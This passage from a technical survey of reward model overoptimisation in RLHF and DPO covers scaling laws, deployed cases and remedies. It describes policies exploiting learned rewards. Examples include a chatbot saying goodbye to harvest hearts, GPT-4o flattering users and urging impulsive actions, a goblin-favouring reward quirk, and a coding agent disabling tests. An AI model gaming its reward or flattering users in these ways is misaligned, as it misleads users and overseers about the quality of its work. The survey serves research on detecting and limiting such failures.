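For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers, so the amount of sampling required limits how much damage best-of-n can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and its gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

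Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is a harder test than fitting existing data. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which are the only scores a developer without a gold model can see.

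### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and reached higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as size grew. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons made little difference. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

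Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and data. This may not hold for other kinds of reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that reason before they score an answer. On test comparisons, these beat models that score directly, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy optimises their scores.

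A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. With only two sizes tested, this is limited evidence that a more capable policy doesn't exploit a proxy sooner. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

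Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be used to set the limit for the other. The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

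They also used their curve to predict the effect of collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimization. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, retraining slows overoptimization but yields less with each round, which is consistent with the logarithmic formula.

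### Capacity, data and noise

A proxy can differ from the gold model because its model class can't express the gold model's scores, because it had too few comparisons, or because the labels were noisy. The noiseless labels rule out the third cause. The size experiments hold the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, so they mainly vary how closely the model class can match the gold model. They don't completely isolate error caused by the model class, because larger proxies also learned faster from additional data.

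Noise of a simple kind couldn't cause the downturn anyway. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that when the proxy score rises by 1, the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the policy gets half the improvement that the proxy predicts, but more optimisation never makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike the training data, where the proxy makes systematic errors. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies that omit attributes.

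In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that overoptimization can persist even with unlimited data. They assume that the true human reward generally lies outside the model class, so the best-fitting reward depends on which answers the data compare, just as it depended on the mix of technical and casual questions in the earlier example. Here training changes the mix of answers, because developers fit the proxy to the initial policy's answers and then use it to score a policy that gives different ones.

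In a small experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the proxy was a network with only four hidden units, and optimising it first raised and then lowered the true reward. They then refitted the network to the same comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy was likely to produce. After three rounds of training, the policy was close to optimal. Since the method used no new labels, a lack of labels can't explain the original failure.

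Ackermann and colleagues' language-model experiments are harder to interpret. In one, the method raised a summariser's win rate, as judged by a gold model, from 63 to 74 percent. But to limit random error, they raised the weights to the power 0.001. Two comparisons whose likelihood under the current policy differs by a factor of a million therefore get weights that differ by at most about 1.4 percent. In a separate run, about two thirds of the improvement came from changing the reference policy for the KL penalty.

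### How far a gold model is from a person

The gold model has the same basic architecture as the proxies, so the true reward would be in the model class of a proxy of the same size. It is outside the class of the smaller proxies only because they are smaller. Ackermann and colleagues describe the design as a simulation of a large proxy imitating a very large "human RM". This treats human judgement as a larger version of the proxy, but people's values may lie much further outside the class. The gold model also gives each answer a single score based only on its text, so cyclic preferences and failures that the text conceals can't arise in these experiments.

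Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. One of their sample questions, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, illustrates this mismatch. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, even though a sponge is the usual answer.

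In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), a gold model built on Llama 3.1 8B matched human preferences on 75.2 percent of the validation data. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably due to people disagreeing with each other. A gold model can show how proxies fail without matching people exactly, but if its score peaks at 20 nats, human approval might still peak elsewhere.

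### The same pattern in DPO

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged how often the results beat the summaries in the dataset. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty with each of three losses. If $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected answer, the losses are

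$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \text{IPO: } (z-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\, 1-z).$$

With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with a weak penalty often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger ones, but correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward was not visibly related to the win rate.

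Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their formula, so the results are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow a particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons don't determine the probabilities of most answers. Suppose the reference policy gives each of three answers a third of the probability, and the data consist of two comparisons between A and B, with each winning once. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that gives them 50 percent each fits the data as well as one that gives them 1 percent each and the third answer 98 percent. In a toy environment with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability to sequences that were not in the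 data.

This is ambiguity, which more varied comparisons could reduce. Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example fails instead because its policy has too few parameters, so unlimited data don't help. The summarisation experiments can't separate these causes. Differences between human and GPT-4 preferences may also contribute, since people labelled the training data but GPT-4 judged the summaries.

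### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the average gain over a policy that ignores the rewards is at most

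$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the KL budget. Raising the average of a normally distributed reward by $x$ standard deviations requires at least $x^2/2$ nats, so $K$ nats can raise it by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The data contain no information about the other answers, so a policy can expect only average reward from them. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, even with Bradley–Terry noise.

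They conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with $\log(pM)$. For example, with $p = 0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit is 6.4 nats, or best-of-n with about 1,600 answers, and the gain is at most $3.6\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats and the bound on the gain to $4.2\sigma$. Since $p$ is a stylised quantity that a developer can't readily measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget as data grow than for setting the first one.

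To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance in this peak score, compared with 80 percent for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57 percent for a line in $M$.

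The pattern also held for an idealised version of KL-penalised reinforcement learning and for noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. A linear function of $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent. The difference between the two formulas was significant for the larger proxies with noiseless labels but not for the smallest. With either formula, each additional comparison adds much less than the one before.

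The theory doesn't include a limited reward class. The proxy in its construction gives each answer its expected reward given the data, so on average a policy earns the reward that the proxy predicts. Optimising such a proxy too far brings no further gain but does no harm, so the formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall. Real proxies lack this property, and the bound doesn't show where the decline begins for them. The reported fits also test the height of the peak, not the recommended budget.

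The theory makes another strong assumption, that rewards are independent. If people value accuracy in every answer, a few comparisons can reveal a lot about answers that nobody compared, and the gain could exceed the bound. The theory also requires someone to choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

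### Real users in place of a gold model

Researchers who want more realism often replace the gold model with another language model, such as GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 nano. Companies that run chatbots can use human reactions instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart, which happens about once in 1,000 replies. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had directly optimised for hearts, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts, so it looked like an excellent proxy.

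Han and colleagues then added this reward to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with three different weights, and tested the resulting models on at least a million live prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

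Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Both optimised models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Optimizing the proxy was still increasing hearts at the highest weight, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. But hearts were an incomplete measure of what people wanted, and gold-model experiments leave out this mismatch between labels and intent. The size of the harm is uncertain because the helpfulness scores come from another reward model, not from users. The smaller increase in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent.

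### Cases in deployed chatbots

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure that reached the public. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

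The model looked good in offline tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The live trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings were the wrong target. Because several changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

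In a later case, the fault was much more visible. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI found a reward signal that favoured answers mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures over otherwise similar answers. The signal came from training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of these mentions, so it used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

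The habit also spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI attributes this to later training, which can reinforce a rewarded quirk elsewhere, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. According to *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

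## Limiting how hard a learned reward is optimised

OpenAI could remove the reward that favoured goblins because it had found the fault. A developer who knows that a learned reward is wrong, but not where, has to find another way to make optimising it safer. Most remedies either keep the policy near behaviour that people already trust or lower the scores of doubtful answers, and each depends on an assumption about the error.

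### When a KL penalty fails

The usual remedy is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

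Suppose the proxy overstates an answer's reward by more than $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy. Overstatements above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 in average proxy reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. A policy can get the same gain with less divergence by using rarer answers. If one in 100,000 of its answers is overstated by more than a million, the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the probability were instead $e^{-t}$, an exponential tail, both policies would diverge from the reference policy by about 10 nats.

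The gain in learned reward in this example comes entirely from error, so the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers with large errors. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward levels off at 1. (The paper gives the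 limit as 0, but strict selection favours the mediocre answers whose true reward is closest to 1.) A missing feature often makes the error depend on the true reward, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores that the 7-billion-parameter Starling model gave to 16,000 chatbot answers were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence from the original language model and raise the average score by only 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in these models, although the search covered only a tiny share of possible texts. Other rewards, such as trading profits, do have heavy tails. Capping them prevents the overoptimisation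 that heavy tails cause, but also hides large real gains and losses.

Staying close to the reference policy can also cause problems later in training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of reasoning models can amplify reward hacking when the models later learn online.

### A penalty that grows faster with rarity

*Correlated Proxies* proposes replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

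$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1,$$

which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from errors above 1,000 to errors above a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million. If the error has a standard deviation of $s$ under the reference policy, optimisation can increase the average overstatement by at most $s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, even with a heavy tail.

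The argument assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $\rho > 0$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be a policy's gains over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

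For example, suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and the proxy reward has risen by 1 standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If the divergence is 10, the true reward could have fallen by as much as 1.1. The correlation reflects errors from every source, including missing features. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

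For tasks with many steps, the theorem compares how often two policies visit each situation rather than how similar their actions are, because similar actions can lead to very different situations. For example, a policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at every step acts much like the reference policy, but the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. With one answer per prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

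The experiments used three simulators and a language model, for which a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
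| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (not run) |

The KL and chi-squared penalties both prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted optimisation. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear. In the pandemic task, where the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with more than 80 percent in the traffic and glucose tasks. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The results also use whichever strength of each penalty scored best on the true reward, which a developer couldn't observe.

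Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their guarantee is

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \rho\, G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.2 instead of 0.19 and a worst loss of 1.0 instead of 1.1. Both bounds become positive when the divergence falls below 2.78, so the new bound guarantees a better worst case but doesn't let the policy move further before a loss becomes possible.

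Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method, as expected, because they were optimised for the worst case. A more informative test added features that were absent during training. The general method's performance barely dropped, but a version that assumed a known list of features lost much of its advantage. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose the correlation. They searched for values that worked and ended up with a range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Measuring the real correlation would require true rewards for a sample of behaviour.

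### Ensembles and pessimism

Another approach is to train several reward models and give less credit to answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) fitted five models to the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose the models give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give another answer 1. Taking the mean ranks the first answer higher, with 2 against 1. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, with 1 against −2, and so does subtracting half the variance from the mean, with 1 against 0.

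The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, the team flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped. Final gold scores were about 30 percent higher than with a single model when no labels were flipped, and up to about 75 percent higher when some were.

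In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who can change the distribution of possible rewards for an answer but pays a cost of $\lambda$ per nat of KL divergence. The worst average reward the adversary can achieve is

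$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the formula approaches the mean score, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, it equals $\mu - s^2/(2\lambda)$. The formula helps only if the spread of the scores reflects how wrong they are likely to be.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to the implicit rewards of several DPO policies. It treats each reward as an independent estimate of the true reward, so it guards against having too little data, whereas AuxDPO addresses a policy class that is too small.

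Ensembles seem to help less with human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, the best-of-n summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the initial policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90 percent. But reinforcement learning against the more varied ensemble still exploited errors that its members shared. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of the assistant answers in the training data, but in roughly 50 percent of answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers. The paper attributes this to the policy moving far from the training data, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

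### Why agreement within one class proves little

The earlier reward model with a single weight on length settled at 0.49 per 100 words, although the right weight for casual questions was −0.85. If a developer trains five such models, each on its own 10,000 comparisons, their weights will typically fall within a few hundredths of 0.49. All five will be wrong by about 1.3 on casual questions, but a penalty of half the variance across the models will be only about 0.0002. More data brings the weights even closer together, because the models all converge to the same wrong reward.

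Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores from an ensemble of judges can't show whether the judges are all right or all wrong in the same way. Each judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Telling these cases apart therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

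Adding judges also helps less when their errors are partly shared. If the errors of $J$ equally noisy judges have an average correlation of $c$, averaging the judges reduces error as much as averaging $J/(1+(J-1)c)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a very large number of judges is equivalent to at most two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

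They also had five judges score 32 answers that a small language model gave to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, although 37 percent had a correct answer among the 32. Compared with using a single judge, averaging made the selected answers' scores less inflated and modestly improved the choices. None of the more elaborate rules, including the pessimistic ones, reliably picked more correct answers than the plain average.

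### Treating a written reward as evidence

Ensembles look for uncertainty in differences between models. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, look for it in the situations that a designer had in mind. If a designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$, the robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,\big]\Big),$$

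where $w^*$ are the true weights and $\phi(\xi)$ are the features of the path $\xi$ that the written reward produces. A written reward is thus likely if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are plausible.

In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and doesn't think about lava. Suppose the robot initially considers rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for crossing lava equally likely. The training map has no lava, so the written reward is equally probable under all three, and the robot learns nothing about which is right. If crossing saves 2 points of travel time, the robot gains 2 on average by crossing. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward assumes it would lose 8 and goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes a less extreme rule that compares each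 state's reward with that of some baseline features.

The method still requires the true reward to be among the candidates. In the harder tests, the designer had built no lava detector, but the robot avoided lava because its raw sensor readings differed from those of familiar terrain. If lava had produced the same readings as dirt, no candidate could have penalised it. The method can therefore recover a feature missing from the written reward only if the robot's inputs capture it.

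*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the robot must know which rewards the designer could have written. A wrong assumption about these could mislead it, just as a wrong assumption about the bags on the shelf misled the robot watching the shopper. The original tests used small gridworlds, so they are weak evidence for systems with richer inputs.

### Sampling from the better part of a trusted distribution

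Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a remedy, the quantilizer, that needs no model of the proxy reward's error (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer ranks the possible answers by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top share $q$ of a trusted distribution, such as the reference policy's answers. No answer becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm from single answers is at most $1/q$ times its level under that distribution, whatever the proxy leaves out.

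*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares choosing by a proxy reward to picking an apple from a heap that contains one rotten apple. If there are 1,000 apples and the proxy gives the rotten one its top score, a maximiser always takes it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 100 top-scoring apples, so it takes the rotten one 1 percent of the time. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

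The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. The guarantee also weakens when harm depends on several choices together. If a system picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps, some plans become about a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a quantilizer has to rank whole plans rather than individual steps. For values that concern pairs of answers, such as giving two applicants the same verdict, a pair can become $1/q^2$ times as likely.

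According to *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (University of Cambridge, 2019), which summarises work by Carey, quantilization has the best guarantee when the demonstrations are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, either imitating the demonstrations or optimising fully has a better guarantee. Sampling many answers and choosing among the best is easy, but training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

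### Fresh labels during training

New human labels provide the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. In the length example, the model predicts that people will choose the longer answer to a casual question 62 percent of the time, but they choose it only 30 percent of the time. Collecting 100 new comparisons would be enough to reveal the difference.

Refitting the model to those comparisons would only move the error to technical questions. New labels can show that the model is missing a feature, but someone still has to add it.

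Frequent relabelling can still compensate for a missing feature near the current policy. In the earlier example, where the policy swings either side of the 300 words people prefer, refitting the reward model after every 10-word change would keep the policy close to 300. This takes many labels, and returns diminished in the experiments on iterated RLHF.

Requesting labels where an ensemble's members disagree may not reduce the number of labels needed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which this did no better than choosing comparisons at random, and disagreement can't reveal errors that all the members share. Measuring shared error precisely also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab's method for bounding it gave no useful bound with 80 pairs of maths answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

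New labels also can't correct for behaviour that labellers fail to notice, such as a coding agent disabling tests. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator often adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

### Matching remedies to errors

More data of the same kind can reduce the errors in the first two columns below, but not those in the last two.

| Remedy | Finite data | Label noise | Missing feature | Values no scalar reward expresses |
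|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Helps if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward | Same | Can delay harm, without a guarantee | Can preserve good behaviour the reference policy already has |
| Chi-squared penalty | Bounds the loss if the correlation is known | Same | Same, if the proxy still correlates with the true reward | No guarantee, because the theorem assumes a true reward |
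| Pessimistic ensemble | Helps where members disagree | Worked with 25% of labels flipped | Helps only if some members have the feature | Doesn't help if every member gives a single score |
| Inverse reward design | Helps in situations the designer didn't consider | Allows for an imperfect designer, not noisy comparisons | Helps if the robot's inputs and candidate rewards include the feature | Doesn't help |
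| Quantilization | Limits harm to $1/q$ times the trusted level | Same | Same | Same for harm from one answer or plan, weaker for harm from several together |
| Fresh labels | Help, with diminishing returns | Average out random mistakes | Reveal the gap and can compensate near the current policy | Can reveal a poor fit but not repair it |
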